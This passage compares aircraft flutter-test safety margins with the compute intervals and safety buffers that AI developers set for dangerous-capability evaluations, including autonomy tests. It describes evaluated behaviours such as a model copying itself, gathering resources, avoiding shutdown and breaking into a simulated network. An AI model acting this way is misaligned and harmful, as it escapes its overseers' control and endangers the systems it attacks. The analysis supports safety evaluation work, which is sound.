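This worked well in tests of a KC-135 tanker fitted with winglets, small upright surfaces at the wingtips. As the speed rose, vibrations at about 2.6 and 3.0 hertz began to interact, and damping fell gradually. The team stopped when it was no longer safe to continue. Kehoe credits the adequate warning mainly to this slow decline.

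In a test of an F-16 carrying missiles, bombs and fuel tanks, the vibration stopped growing once it reached a certain size, so the pilot could safely fly to the speed at which damping reached zero. This gave engineers a rare chance to check a forecast of that speed. A straight line through the earlier measurements had predicted it closely.

These successes do not show that the method is reliable in general. Both cases involved gradual changes, and the F-16 was safe to test because its vibration was self-limiting. Damping may not change linearly with speed, which is one reason Kehoe distrusts extrapolation.

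### The Zimmerman–Weissenburger flutter margin

In 1964, the engineers Zimmerman and Weissenburger proposed combining the frequencies and damping of the two vibrations that lead to flutter into one number. Let *f*₁ and *f*₂ be the frequencies, and let *d*₁ and *d*₂ be the rates at which the vibrations die away, in the same units. For each vibration, let *W* = *f*² + *d*². One way to write their flutter margin *F* is

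*F* = *d*₁*d*₂ × [((*W*₂ − *W*₁) / (*d*₁ + *d*₂))² + 4(*d*₁*W*₂ + *d*₂*W*₁) / (*d*₁ + *d*₂)]

*F* is positive while both vibrations die away and reaches zero when one of them stops doing so. For a wing with only two important vibrations, at a constant Mach number, it varies with dynamic pressure approximately as

*F* = *B*₀ + *B*₁*q* + *B*₂*q*²

Measurements at three dynamic pressures are enough to find the three constants, and therefore the value of *q* at which *F* reaches zero.

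The next table shows an invented wing on which both vibrations die away at a rate of 0.1 hertz at every test point. At 5 hertz, a vibration's amplitude halves in about five and a half cycles. The values of *F* come from unrounded frequencies.

| Dynamic pressure (kPa) | Lower frequency (Hz) | Higher frequency (Hz) | Flutter margin *F* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.02 | 5.82 | 79.8 |
| 20 | 4.07 | 5.60 | 56.0 |
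| 30 | 4.20 | 5.33 | 29.7 |

The damping rate is the same at all three points, so the damping trend gives no sign of flutter. But the frequencies are getting closer and *F* is falling. A quadratic curve through the three values of *F* reaches zero at 40.3 kPa, which is where this wing flutters. The damping starts to fall only when the frequencies meet at 40.0 kPa. The wing therefore goes from well damped to fluttering with a speed increase of less than half a percent, or under 2 knots at 400 knots.

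The forecast improves with more data. A straight line through the first two values of *F* would put flutter at 43.5 kPa, which overestimates the flutter speed by 4 percent. The third point shows that *F* follows a curve.

The flutter margin is also less sensitive than the damping trend to errors in damping, which is hard to measure accurately in flight. If engineers underestimated one of the two damping rates by half at 30 kPa, *F* would be only about 12 percent too low. However, Lind cautions that the method predicts the correct speed only if flutter involves a simple combination of vibrations and the team has accurate damping values for them. A large aircraft with engines and fuel tanks on its wings may have many vibrations at similar frequencies.

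### The flutterometer

*Flutterometer* (Lind and Brenner, 2000) introduced a tool that combines flight data with a mathematical model of the aircraft. At each test point, engineers compare the measured response with the model's prediction to estimate how wrong the model might be about stiffness, damping and air forces. The tool then searches for the lowest speed at which any version of the model within those error ranges would flutter.

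The tool gives a worst-case estimate of the flutter speed instead of a best guess, and updates it at each test point, much as some dose designs revise their estimates after each group of patients. Because its model includes the physics of flutter, it can also give an estimate from low-speed data, before damping has begun to fall.

The estimate still depends on a reasonable starting model, which can be difficult to build even for a simple structure. In the first computer model of NASA's test wing, tiny changes in mass produced very large changes in the predicted flutter speed. The model also could not match both the frequencies and the shapes of the vibrations measured on the ground. Lind's team replaced it with one that took its masses from the original model and its frequencies and vibration shapes from the measurements.

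### How early the forecasts are useful

The NASA test wing eventually fluttered in flight, so engineers could compare each prediction with what happened. *Flight-Test Evaluation of Flutter Prediction Methods* (Lind, 2003) uses the flight data to compare damping trends, the Zimmerman–Weissenburger margin, two other methods based only on measurements, and one based on a model.

NASA Tech Briefs' *Flight-Test Evaluation of Flutter-Prediction Methods* (2003) recommends using the flutterometer at low speed for a cautious first estimate, then relying heavily on the measurement-based methods at high speed to find the exact flutter speed. The methods that are most precise near flutter are therefore less useful early on, when a team has the most freedom to plan its steps.

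During the NASA flights, engineers in the control room deliberately went past the flutterometer's limit, using damping as their main guide, to find out how conservative the tool was. A team testing an aircraft with people on board would have good reason to stop at the limit, and might then rule out safe speeds.

Other comparisons found no single best method. *Flutter Prediction from Flight Flutter Test Data* (Dimitriadis and Cooper, 2001) found that estimating the structure's equations of motion worked best for simple systems, while damping trends and the envelope function were most reliable for larger ones. The envelope function uses measurements to track how the outline of a vibration changes as it dies away.

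The wind-tunnel study at five Mach numbers compared four ways of estimating damping when only turbulence shook the model. Two of them, peak-hold and cross-spectrum, gave reliable results and were the easiest to use during a test. But the researchers reached definite flutter only at Mach 0.82, so they could not check the forecasts against actual flutter at the other four.

One small wing and a few models are limited evidence for full-size aircraft. Better evidence is hard to collect because fully checking a forecast requires flying until the structure flutters, which few structures can do safely.

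### When the change comes between test points

A forecast from earlier test points may fail if flutter begins abruptly before the next point. Lind and Brenner (1999), in *On-Line Analysis during a Flight Test*, call this danger explosive flutter. Kehoe doubts that teams could predict such a change accurately and quickly enough to avoid it.

In his view, the most dangerous part of a step is the acceleration from one test point to the next. When he was writing, engineers calculated damping only at the test points. Between points, they watched the raw signals and relied on intuition and experience. They might have very little time to react, because a vibration at 10 hertz that grows by 10 percent per cycle becomes about 17 times as large in three seconds.

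The FAA warns that damping may rise sharply and then fall just as sharply into violent flutter. Under its guidance for small aircraft, steadily increasing damping can still justify testing more than two speeds in a flight, provided that the data show no sign of a coming change. A rising trend suggests that the current speed is safe but may reveal little about the speed at which damping will start to fall. The team needs calculations to estimate that speed, which is why the FAA strongly recommends a full flutter analysis before flight tests.

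The calculations may also show that a flight test would be too dangerous. If the predicted damping falls steeply to zero inside the planned flight envelope or at its edge, the FAA advises against flying the test.

Forecasts are especially unreliable near the speed of sound. A trend measured at Mach 0.7 reflects a different airflow pattern from the one at Mach 0.95, and the simple curve for *F* no longer applies when the Mach number changes. Shock waves can also make a control surface vibrate rapidly, a problem called buzz. Kehoe cites 21 cases of buzz near the speed of sound between 1947 and 1956, and says prototypes of the F-100 and F-14 fighters had rudder buzz. The FAA lists shock effects and buzz among the problems that current analysis cannot handle well, so teams have to look for them in flight.

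For large aircraft, the FAA wants test teams to look for a clear trend in damping as they approach the highest speed they will demonstrate. If they cannot find one, they should test enough points to be confident that nothing is getting worse. Kehoe instead recommended comparing predicted and measured damping in real time throughout the acceleration. That would remove the need for separate holds, but it requires shaking the aircraft constantly and analysing the response fast enough to act on it.

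### The 15 percent margin

Because forecasts can fail, American rules require a margin beyond the speeds an aircraft is designed to reach. The manufacturer of a large aircraft must show that, in normal condition, the aircraft is free of flutter throughout the design dive envelope and up to 15 percent beyond it in equivalent airspeed. An aircraft with a design dive speed of 350 knots must be free of flutter up to about 402 knots, a margin of about 32 percent in dynamic pressure.

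The manufacturer has to apply the margin in two ways, at constant height and at constant Mach number. Suppose the limit is Mach 0.8 at 40,000 feet. Adding 15 percent to the speed at that height takes the aircraft to Mach 0.92, where shock waves may be stronger. This mainly checks for the effects of a higher Mach number. Adding 15 percent to the equivalent airspeed while staying at Mach 0.8 means descending to about 34,000 feet, where the air is denser. This isolates the effect of higher dynamic pressure. If the design limit is below Mach 1, the manufacturer may end the extended range at Mach 1, as long as damping does not fall rapidly near the design limit.

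The margin was larger in the mid-1940s, when American rules required 20 percent on airspeed, based on Army Air Corps research, to ensure that the airframe was stiff enough. If flutter begins at a dynamic pressure proportional to stiffness, a structure with a 15 percent speed margin can lose about 24 percent of its stiffness before it would flutter at the design dive speed, and one with a 20 percent margin can lose about 31 percent.

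Pilots normally test the aircraft only up to its demonstrated dive speed, where this buffer begins. Engineers use calculations, sometimes with wind-tunnel models, to show that it would remain stable beyond that speed. The flight tests support the margin indirectly by checking whether the aircraft behaves as the calculations predict. The rule also requires the flights to show, in the FAA's words, "no large and rapid reduction in damping" near the top speed. A steep fall in damping there would suggest that flutter might begin at a slightly higher speed, even if the aircraft was still stable at the last test point.

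For small aircraft, the FAA suggests a larger buffer when calculations predict that flutter will set in abruptly. If damping falls by half over 5 to 10 knots, the speed at which it reaches zero should be at least 20 percent above the design dive speed. For a design dive speed of 250 knots, that leaves at least 50 knots between the last planned test and predicted flutter, or five of the 10-knot steps in the earlier example.

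## The compute intervals AI developers proposed, and the margin behind them

AI developers have also tried to leave a margin between their tests and the level they fear, measured in effective compute instead of speed. Between September 2023 and October 2024, four companies published rules for how much a model could grow before they assessed it again.

### The published rules

In September 2023, Anthropic became the first developer to propose an interval. It committed to testing its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, including during training runs, and also every three months. It included the three-month interval because developers keep finding better ways to fine-tune a model and better tools to give it, so a model can become more capable long after its main training has ended.

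OpenAI followed in December with its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023). Staff would test models as often as needed to catch "any non-trivial capability change", including every time effective compute more than doubled and after any major algorithmic breakthrough. OpenAI set no calendar interval for the tests, although a dedicated team would report on the risks every month.

Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, chose a wider interval in May 2024. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* set a goal of testing models at every sixfold rise in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. By the company's rough estimate, a sixfold rise corresponds to a model 2 to 2.5 times as large. Google called the framework exploratory and planned to put it into practice by early 2025.

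The South Korean internet company NAVER (2024) aimed to assess its most advanced systems every three months, or sooner if their performance rose sixfold. The rule covered only the risk of people losing control of AI, and NAVER handled misuse separately. NAVER mentioned computing power only as a possible indicator of performance. A sixfold rise in performance is hard to interpret, because a model that answers 20 percent of test questions correctly cannot answer six times as many.

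In October 2024, Anthropic kept its fourfold compute interval but lengthened the time interval from three months to six. It also divided the work into two stages. Staff would first run automated tests to see whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one they had fully assessed. If it was, they would carry out a comprehensive assessment, ideally within about a month. Anthropic's May 2025 version kept the same rule.

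| Developer and date | When the next assessment is due | Wording | Stated buffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | 4x effective compute, and every three months | Commitment ("will conduct") | 6x ("aimed to set") |
| OpenAI, December 2023 | More than 2x effective compute, or a major algorithmic breakthrough | Commitment to test "continually", which "would include" each doubling | None |
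| Google, May 2024 | 6x effective compute, and every three months of fine-tuning progress | Aim ("aiming to evaluate") | 6x, or three months of fine-tuning |
| NAVER, 2024 | Every three months, or sooner at 6x performance | Goal for the three months ("our goal"); "will" for the sixfold rise | None |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | 4x effective compute, or six months of accumulated improvements | Commitment ("will") | None |

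OpenAI worded its commitment more firmly in a summary that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, promising to evaluate all its frontier models, "including at every 2x effective compute increase during training runs". None of these companies was legally required to keep to its interval, and each could change it. The excerpts in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) show that OpenAI and Google had dropped their compute multiples by December 2025, and NAVER's *AI Safety Framework 2.0* (2026) has none either.

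The differences matter most during a large training run. Suppose a company last assessed a model with an effective compute of 1 unit and now plans to train one with 10 units. If it tested at every doubling, it would stop to test at 2, 4 and 8 units. With a fourfold interval it would test only at 4 units, and with a sixfold interval only at 6.

### Why the buffer has to be larger than the interval

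In 2023, Anthropic gave two reasons, besides the slowness of serious tests, why a developer might pass a dangerous level by accident. Developers train models in a few separate sizes, so capability rises in jumps, and testing a half-trained model takes effort.

Anthropic's solution was to design tests that give early warning. It aimed for a buffer of six times effective compute, so that a model that only just triggered the warning would need about six times as much to become dangerous. It made the buffer larger than the fourfold interval so that training could continue safely while staff ran the tests.

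The earlier comparison of steps and buffers gives a general condition. Let *A* be the effective compute at which a model first sets off the alarm, *r* the interval between tests and *b* the buffer, so that the dangerous level is *bA*. If a test just below *A* finds nothing, the next one comes just below *rA*, and the model is still below the dangerous level if

*rA* ≤ *bA*, or simply *r* ≤ *b*

The remaining margin at that point is *b* / *r*. With Anthropic's numbers, it is 6 / 4, or 1.5, so effective compute could grow by another 50 percent before the model became dangerous.

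The margin would usually be larger than this, because the last test before the alarm level is unlikely to fall just below it. If that test is equally likely to fall anywhere in the interval on a logarithmic scale, the next test comes at a median of 2*A*, which leaves a margin of a factor of 3.

The factor of 1.5 had to cover any training that took place during the tests and any errors in the tests themselves. Anthropic warned that a half-trained model may perform worse than expected for its compute, partly because its fine-tuning is incomplete. To make up for this, Anthropic relied on the same factor and on some fine-tuning before each mid-training test.

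### Google's equal numbers

Google planned to run a set of "early warning evaluations" at every sixfold increase in compute. It also used a sixfold buffer, meaning it was confident that a model would pass these evaluations, and so raise the alarm, before coming within a sixfold increase of a capability threshold.

Suppose the threshold is at 600 units of effective compute and the alarm level is at 100. A test at 99 units finds nothing, and the next one is due at 594, which only just satisfies the condition. If training continues during the second test and adds 10 percent, the model reaches 653 units and passes the threshold before staff have the results. Under Anthropic's rule, the second test would come at 396 units, and the same 10 percent increase would take the model only to 436.

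Google could have avoided the problem by stopping training for every test, or by designing tests that raised the alarm earlier than it had promised. If a model set off the alarm before protections were ready, Google planned either to pause deployment or development or to take extra measures, such as running more precise tests. In the worst case, a pause would still work if training had already stopped for the test, but more precise tests would probably come too late.

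Google's buffer also covered either six times the compute or three months of fine-tuning. Between two tests, a model could receive nearly six times the compute and nearly three months of fine-tuning, and a buffer only just large enough for one of them would then be too small.

### OpenAI's forecasts

OpenAI proposed the shortest interval but gave no numerical buffer. It sorted risks into four levels, from "low" to "critical", in each of four areas: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. With protections in place, a model had to be rated "medium" or below to be deployed and "high" or below to be developed further.

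The "high" level therefore serves as a warning before "critical". In the autonomy category, for example, a "high" model can carry out new, open-ended machine-learning tasks in a company's working code, while a "critical" one might do AI research entirely by itself. OpenAI did not estimate how much effective compute separates the two levels. If the gap is more than twofold, testing at every doubling will catch a "high" model before it becomes "critical", as long as the tests are accurate and training stops while staff run them. If the gap is smaller, a model could go from below "high" to "critical" between two tests.

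For the "high" level itself, OpenAI relied on forecasts. It planned to start strengthening security if its staff predicted that a model would reach that level, and to have the stronger security in place by the time one did. In one of its example scenarios, staff discover a much better prompting technique and then predict that a model still in training will reach the "critical" level for cyberattacks within six months. OpenAI stops training that model until it has suitable protections.

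A good forecast is more useful than a fixed buffer because the company can also use it to estimate how long it has to prepare. But the forecast has to predict specific dangerous skills, and OpenAI was still planning research into how these grow with scale. Mowshowitz thought the biggest danger in OpenAI's approach was that the company might fail to anticipate what was coming in the most dangerous situations, when something changes abruptly. Forecasts that extend a trend are weakest in those situations, as flight-test engineers' damping forecasts are when flutter begins abruptly.

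A short interval also does little good if the company sets its thresholds too high. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a summary on an online forum, supports making safety decisions depend on tests but expresses hope that OpenAI will lower its thresholds in the finished version.

### If the buffer is smaller than planned

Anthropic only "aimed" for a sixfold buffer, and nobody could check its size without knowing the level at which a model becomes dangerous. The next table gives the chance, if the true buffer is smaller, that the model has passed that level by the time a test first triggers a warning. The calculation assumes that training stops for each test and that the last test before the warning is equally likely to fall anywhere in the interval, again measured as a ratio.

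| True buffer | Tests every 2x | Tests every 4x | Tests every 6x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6x | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 4x | 0% | 0% | 23% |
| 3x | 0% | 21% | 39% |
| 2x | 0% | 50% | 61% |
| 1.5x | 42% | 71% | 77% |

With a fourfold interval, a developer that believes it has a sixfold buffer will still catch the model in time if the true buffer is a third smaller. If the true buffer is only twofold, the developer has an even chance of finding out too late. Testing at every doubling, as OpenAI proposed, protects against much larger errors. This is the best argument for OpenAI's interval, though OpenAI did not make it.

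### Building a buffer into a test

A test measures what a model can do, not how much more compute would make it dangerous, so a developer cannot set a test to trigger at a sixth of the dangerous level of compute. Anthropic tried to address this problem in its 2023 tests for autonomy.

The fear was that a model might copy itself, gather money and computing power, and avoid being shut down. As a provisional test, Anthropic chose five simpler tasks that would each take a human expert roughly two to eight hours. In one, the model had to write a program that spread between poorly protected computers on a closed network. In another, it had to add a feature to well-known open-source software.

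The model had ten attempts at each task, with a budget of roughly $1,000 per attempt, and passed the task if any attempt succeeded. Anthropic reasoned that developers could probably get a model that succeeds 10 percent of the time to succeed much more often. The alarm went off if the model passed at least half of the tasks, meaning three or more of the five. Anthropic described this 50 percent threshold as its way of implementing the buffer.

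If a model is equally good at all five tasks and each attempt is independent, we can work out how sensitive this rule is.

| Success rate per attempt | Chance of passing one task | Chance of setting off the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 32% |
| 10% | 65% | 77% |
| 20% | 89% | 99% |

The test is quite cautious because it would usually catch a model that fails nine attempts out of ten. Real models are probably better at some tasks than others, which would change these figures.

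None of this shows that the buffer is sixfold. To show that, Anthropic would need to know how quickly the share of tasks a model passes rises with effective compute. Suppose this share follows the same kind of S-shaped curve as toxicity in a drug trial, with a slope of θ, and a model becomes dangerous when it passes 90 percent of the tasks. The odds of passing a task then have to rise from 1 (a 50 percent pass rate) to 9, so the buffer is 9^(1/θ). The buffer is ninefold if θ is 1 but only threefold if θ is 2, which is less than Anthropic's fourfold interval. It is larger than fourfold only if θ is below about 1.6. The 90 percent figure is invented, but the buffer would be unknown with any other figure too, because Anthropic published no estimate of the slope.

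The 2023 policy is also inconsistent. Anthropic used the same 50 percent mark on the same tasks both to set off the alarm and to define the autonomy threshold. Read literally, the policy leaves no buffer between them. Any margin would have to lie between the threshold and real harm. Anthropic believed there was one, because it thought a model at this level would be unlikely to survive on its own in the real world or to overcome even simple security measures.

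Anthropic had no comparable rule for biological weapons at the time. It was still working with experts to define which abilities would matter and which measurable signs might precede them.

### What would follow an alarm

Under the 2023 policy, if an alarm was triggered and the protections for the next level were ready, Anthropic would activate them and continue training. Otherwise it would pause training and study the model. If the model turned out to be close to the dangerous level, training would stay paused until the protections were in place.

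Staff might instead decide that the test had gone off too early, with a buffer of more than six, in which case they would write new tests before continuing. This rule is practical, because a test that always goes off is useless. But it allows a company to replace a test after an unwelcome result, much as engineers at the Japanese test reactor raised a temperature limit that their measurements had exceeded. The policy did require staff to confirm that the model was not close to the dangerous level, and Anthropic's board had to approve changes to the policy.

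If a model had already passed the dangerous level, Anthropic would restrict access to it and change the policy to prevent a repeat, for example by shortening the interval between tests.

### The reasons for 2, 4 and 6

Anthropic's reasons explain why the interval should not be very short. If each assessment takes weeks of skilled work, testing at every 10 percent increase would be impractical. The reasons also explain why the buffer should be larger than the interval, but not why the interval should be 4. An interval of 2 with a buffer of 3, or an interval of 8 with a buffer of 12, would leave the same factor of 1.5.

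To choose between these pairs, a developer needs evidence about how much a model's dangerous skills can change over each interval and how early its tests can detect them. Neither Anthropic nor Google published such evidence with its numbers. OpenAI linked its doubling to catching any non-trivial change, but did not show that smaller increases in compute bring only trivial changes. The numbers may reflect sensible judgement, as the fractions of animal doses probably did for the first cancer trials. But cancer researchers had experience with many earlier drugs, whereas no AI developer had yet seen a model cross one of these thresholds.

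For higher levels of risk, Anthropic said it might assess models at every doubling of compute or use a more cautious buffer. Assessing at every doubling, with the same sixfold buffer, would raise the worst-case room from 1.5 to 3.

It also described a way to reduce the work of testing. Staff could start with a simple test, such as multiple choice, and run the thorough tests only if the model did well. A company could then run the simple test much more often than once per fourfold increase, provided that models do well on it before they become dangerous.

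### Criticism from outside

Soon after Anthropic published the fourfold interval, one reader asked online why the company had picked that number. The reader accepted that proper tests take considerable effort, but thought that such a wide gap could leave a lot undetected once models became very large. A model in training with three times the compute of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, would not yet have been due for a test under a fourfold rule, and the reader wanted to know what such a model could do. Neither the 2023 nor the 2024 version of Anthropic's policy explains the choice of a fourfold interval.

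Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had helped to draft the policy, defended the general approach in *RSPs are pauses done right*. In the discussion of the essay, he mostly declined to comment on Anthropic's own version because he wanted to focus on such policies in general. One commenter summed up Anthropic's version as an outline: run tests, have a safety buffer and "assume continuity". The commenter found this acceptable as a start but thought the policy did not yet make any interesting claims.

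The buffer does depend on capabilities growing continuously. Another commenter objected that these policies assume a substantial period in which models set off the alarm but are still safe. If a skill appears abruptly, there may be no such period, whatever the interval. The same commenter thought it unlikely that the next generation of models would threaten human survival, but did not trust anyone's intuition enough to put the risk below 1 percent for each tenfold rise in compute. If a 1 percent risk were spread evenly over each tenfold rise, a fourfold interval would carry a risk of about 0.6 percent. Few people would accept that risk between two tests, and shorter intervals would reduce it only if the tests gave a warning in time.

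Critics also doubted the tests. One warned that some tests would fail to catch problems, perhaps sooner than anyone expected. Hubinger agreed that this was a serious concern but thought it should be solvable for tests of capability, which he said developers could already carry out. A commenter replied that to rule out misuse, testers would need to draw out a model's abilities as well as anyone might learn to do later. This is hard because a thief who steals a model can keep trying new methods for years. A buffer can cover some of these later improvements, but only if the developer enlarges it to allow for them.

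### Anthropic drops the sixfold buffer

Anthropic revised its policy in October 2024, after trying to work within its own rule for a year. It reported that testing every three months had forced its teams to prioritize frequent tests over thorough ones and over improving their methods. Other fields face the same trade-off when they take small steps. Anthropic's account is the main practical evidence that any of these companies gave for choosing an interval, but it concerns the three-month rule, and Anthropic reported nothing similar about the fourfold compute rule.

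Anthropic also removed the sixfold buffer, explaining that the science of testing was not mature enough to predict confidently how large a buffer a model needs. That was a fair assessment, since nobody had shown how to use a test score to calculate how far a model is from being dangerous. But Anthropic kept the fourfold interval, even though the buffer had been the reason for thinking that interval was safe.

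In place of the buffer, staff had to argue that a model was unlikely to reach a threshold without surprising advances in methods for improving it after training, and informally forecast how much its test results would improve before the next assessment. If they could not make the case, Anthropic would treat the model as though it had crossed the threshold. This puts the burden of proof on the company, which is an improvement on a fixed score that might be wrong. But outsiders can no longer compare two published numbers to see whether the interval is too wide.

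Anthropic's policy also allowed the officer responsible for it to respond when an assessment found a model just below a threshold, by limiting further training to less than the usual fourfold increase until stronger protections were ready. If the model would cross the threshold with 20 percent more effective compute, a full fourfold increase would take it to more than three times the threshold level before the next assessment was due, so the officer would have to set a far lower limit. Reactor operators also shorten their steps as they approach criticality, but they measure the remaining distance and have a rule for how much of it to cover. Anthropic left both the estimate and the limit to the officer's judgement.

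## How much an AI model changes over one compute interval

A fourfold interval is cautious only if a model's dangerous abilities change by a limited amount while its effective compute grows fourfold. How much they change depends partly on how a developer measures effective compute, and the companies that proposed intervals defined it differently.

### Three definitions

In 2023, Anthropic suggested tracking effective compute with a measure such as a model's loss on a test set. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text. Staff show the model text it has not seen and record the probability *p* it gives to each token (a word or part of a word) that comes next. The loss is the average of −ln *p*. It is 0 if the model predicts perfectly, 0.69 if it gives each correct token a 50 percent chance, and 4.6 if it gives each a 1 percent chance. Researchers also call the loss "log-perplexity".

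By October 2024, Anthropic had switched to measuring increases by performance on relevant tasks. A fourfold increase now meant the improvement on those tasks expected from four times the training compute. Google defined effective compute as a measure of performance that uses scaling laws to combine model size, dataset size, algorithmic progress and compute into one number. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts a model's loss from its size and the amount of training data.

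All three definitions require a baseline. A developer trains models with a fixed method at several levels of compute, fits a curve to the results, and finds the point on the curve that matches the new model. Task scores are closer to the abilities people fear than loss is, but they estimate effective compute imprecisely when a test becomes too easy. Suppose a model answers 95 of 100 questions correctly, and the score follows the logistic curve from earlier sections with θ equal to 1. The random error of about two points either way then corresponds to a 2.7-fold range of effective compute. At 50 correct answers, the random error is larger in points but corresponds to only a 1.5-fold range.

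### Why six times the compute means about twice the size

Google's remark that a sixfold increase in effective compute corresponds to a model 2 to 2.5 times as large follows from a simple rule. Let *N* be the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and *D* the number of tokens in its training data. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so the compute *C* is

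*C* ≈ 6*ND*

If developers increase the data in proportion to the model's size, *C* grows as *N*². Using six times the compute then makes the model √6, or about 2.45, times as large. Using four times the compute doubles the model's size, and using twice the compute increases it by 41 percent.

The proportional rule comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022), a DeepMind study of the best balance between model size and data. Its three methods gave estimates of *N* growing as *C* to the power of 0.46 to 0.50, so a sixfold increase in *C* would make the best model 2.3 to 2.45 times as large. Google did not explain the lower end of its range, but it may have allowed for better training methods, which raise effective compute without enlarging the model. If better methods supply a factor of 1.5, a sixfold rise in effective compute requires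 only four times the actual compute, and the model only doubles in size.

### What 2x, 4x and 6x do to loss

Hoffmann and colleagues also published a formula for loss:

loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / *N*^0.34 + 410.7 / *D*^0.28

The 1.69 is the part of the loss that no amount of training removes, because nobody can predict text perfectly. With the best balance of *N* and *D*, the rest of the loss shrinks in proportion to *C*^−0.154. Each doubling of compute cuts it by about 10 percent, a fourfold increase by 19 percent, and a sixfold increase by 24 percent.

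The table applies the formula to a model trained with 10²⁵ operations. The last column is the geometric average of the probabilities the model gives to the right token.

| Compute | Relative model size (*N* ∝ √*C*) | Loss | Fall in loss | Average probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1x | 1 | 1.845 | – | 15.8% |
| 2x | 1.41 | 1.830 | 0.016 | 16.0% |
| 4x | 2 | 1.816 | 0.030 | 16.3% |
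| 6x | 2.45 | 1.808 | 0.037 | 16.4% |

Even the sixfold step lowers the total loss by only 2 percent. The exact figures are uncertain because Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the formula to much smaller models. *Chinchilla Scaling: A Replication Attempt* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) later refitted the formula, and with its constants a fourfold increase lowers the loss by 1.1 percent instead of 1.6 percent.

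These falls are so small that a developer has to measure loss very precisely. At this point on the curve, an error of 0.01 in the loss changes the estimate of effective compute by a factor of about 1.5, which is the entire worst-case margin in Anthropic's 2023 numbers.

### A small fall in loss and a large gain on one task

Loss is an average over all kinds of text, and most tokens have little to do with any dangerous skill. Suppose one token in a thousand requires a particular skill, and the probability the model gives the correct token in those cases rises from 1 to 90 percent. The loss on those tokens falls by 4.5, but the average loss falls by only 0.0045. That is less than a third of the fall from one doubling of compute, so the model could acquire the skill without a visible kink in the loss curve.

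Long tasks can also turn gradual improvement into a sudden gain. If a task takes 100 steps and any mistake ruins it, the chance of success is the chance of getting one step right, raised to the 100th power.

| Failure rate per step | Success on one step | Success on all 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 92% | 0.02% |
| 4% | 96% | 1.7% |
| 2% | 98% | 13% |
| 1% | 99% | 37% |
| 0.5% | 99.5% | 61% |

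As a model's score on a test of single steps rose slowly from 92 to 99.5 percent, its score on a test of the whole task would stay near zero at first and then rise rapidly.

How far a model moves down this table in one interval depends on how fast its failure rate falls as compute increases. If the failure rate fell in proportion to the removable part of the loss, a fourfold increase in compute would cut it from 2 to 1.6 percent and raise success on the whole task from 13 to 20 percent. If the same increase halved the failure rate, success would rise to 37 percent. Real models can also correct some of their mistakes, which makes their success rate on long tasks higher than calculated here.

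### One pair of models on several tests

Some of the best recent evidence on abrupt gains comes from two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and its successor GPT-6 Astra. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested both on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol never broke into the network, while GPT-6 Astra did so in every run it completed. It completed 11 runs, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

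Eleven successes in a row would be unlikely if the true success rate were below about 76 percent. The success rates might be lower against a real company, because the institute had switched off the models' safeguards, used no active defenders, and given the models extra starting access through a set-up error. The contrast between the two models is still striking, and AISI's chief executive said the institute had expected the test to remain difficult for much longer.

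Irregular, a security company, compared the same two models on other tests, and most of its results look more gradual. The table uses the success rates in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. FrontierCyber tests a model on attacks on real software and hardware, and CyScenarioBench tests whether a model can carry out an attack from planning to completion. The last column gives the slope θ that would produce each gain if GPT-6 Astra had four times the effective compute of GPT-5.6 Sol.

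| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Increase in the odds of success | θ for a fourfold step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, easy | 14% | 63% | 10.5x | 1.7 |
| FrontierCyber, medium | 15% | 30% | 2.4x | 0.6 |
| FrontierCyber, hard | 17% | 39% | 3.1x | 0.8 |
| FrontierCyber, elite | 0% | 0% | – | – |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% | 3.9x | 1.0 |

GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on the hard tasks than on the easy ones, so Irregular's difficulty labels may not match how difficult the tasks are for models.

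The fourfold step is an assumption, because none of these comparisons comes with the training compute of the two models. In the earlier example, where a test triggers an alarm at a 50 percent success rate and the danger begins at 90 percent, the buffer is wider than fourfold only if θ is below about 1.6. If GPT-6 Astra had four times the effective compute of GPT-5.6 Sol, only the easy tasks would exceed that limit. If it had only twice as much, every θ in the table would double, and only the medium tasks would stay below the limit.

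Success on Zero Energy would rise even more steeply. Suppose that, with more attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol would have succeeded in one run out of ten, and that GPT-6 Astra's true success rate is 76 percent. The odds then rise 29-fold, θ is about 2.4 for a fourfold step, and the same example gives a buffer of only 2.5. A developer that tested only at fourfold intervals could easily miss the period in which a model sometimes succeeds at such a task.

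Once a model succeeds in every run, its success rate cannot show further improvement. GPT-6 Astra had a perfect score on Zero Energy, and the later GPT-6.2 Astra also broke into it in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, making it about 2.8 times as fast.

### The longer debate about abrupt gains

OpenAI's data show a similar contrast between a gradual fall in loss and sudden achievements. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, reports the loss of the company's models on a fixed set of text. The figures include about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, as listed in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative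 abilities between 0.70 and 0.68.

Pachocki matched most of these abilities to loss levels after seeing what the models could do. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's objection that nobody had predicted which ability would appear at which level. A developer would need such predictions to set a safe interval.

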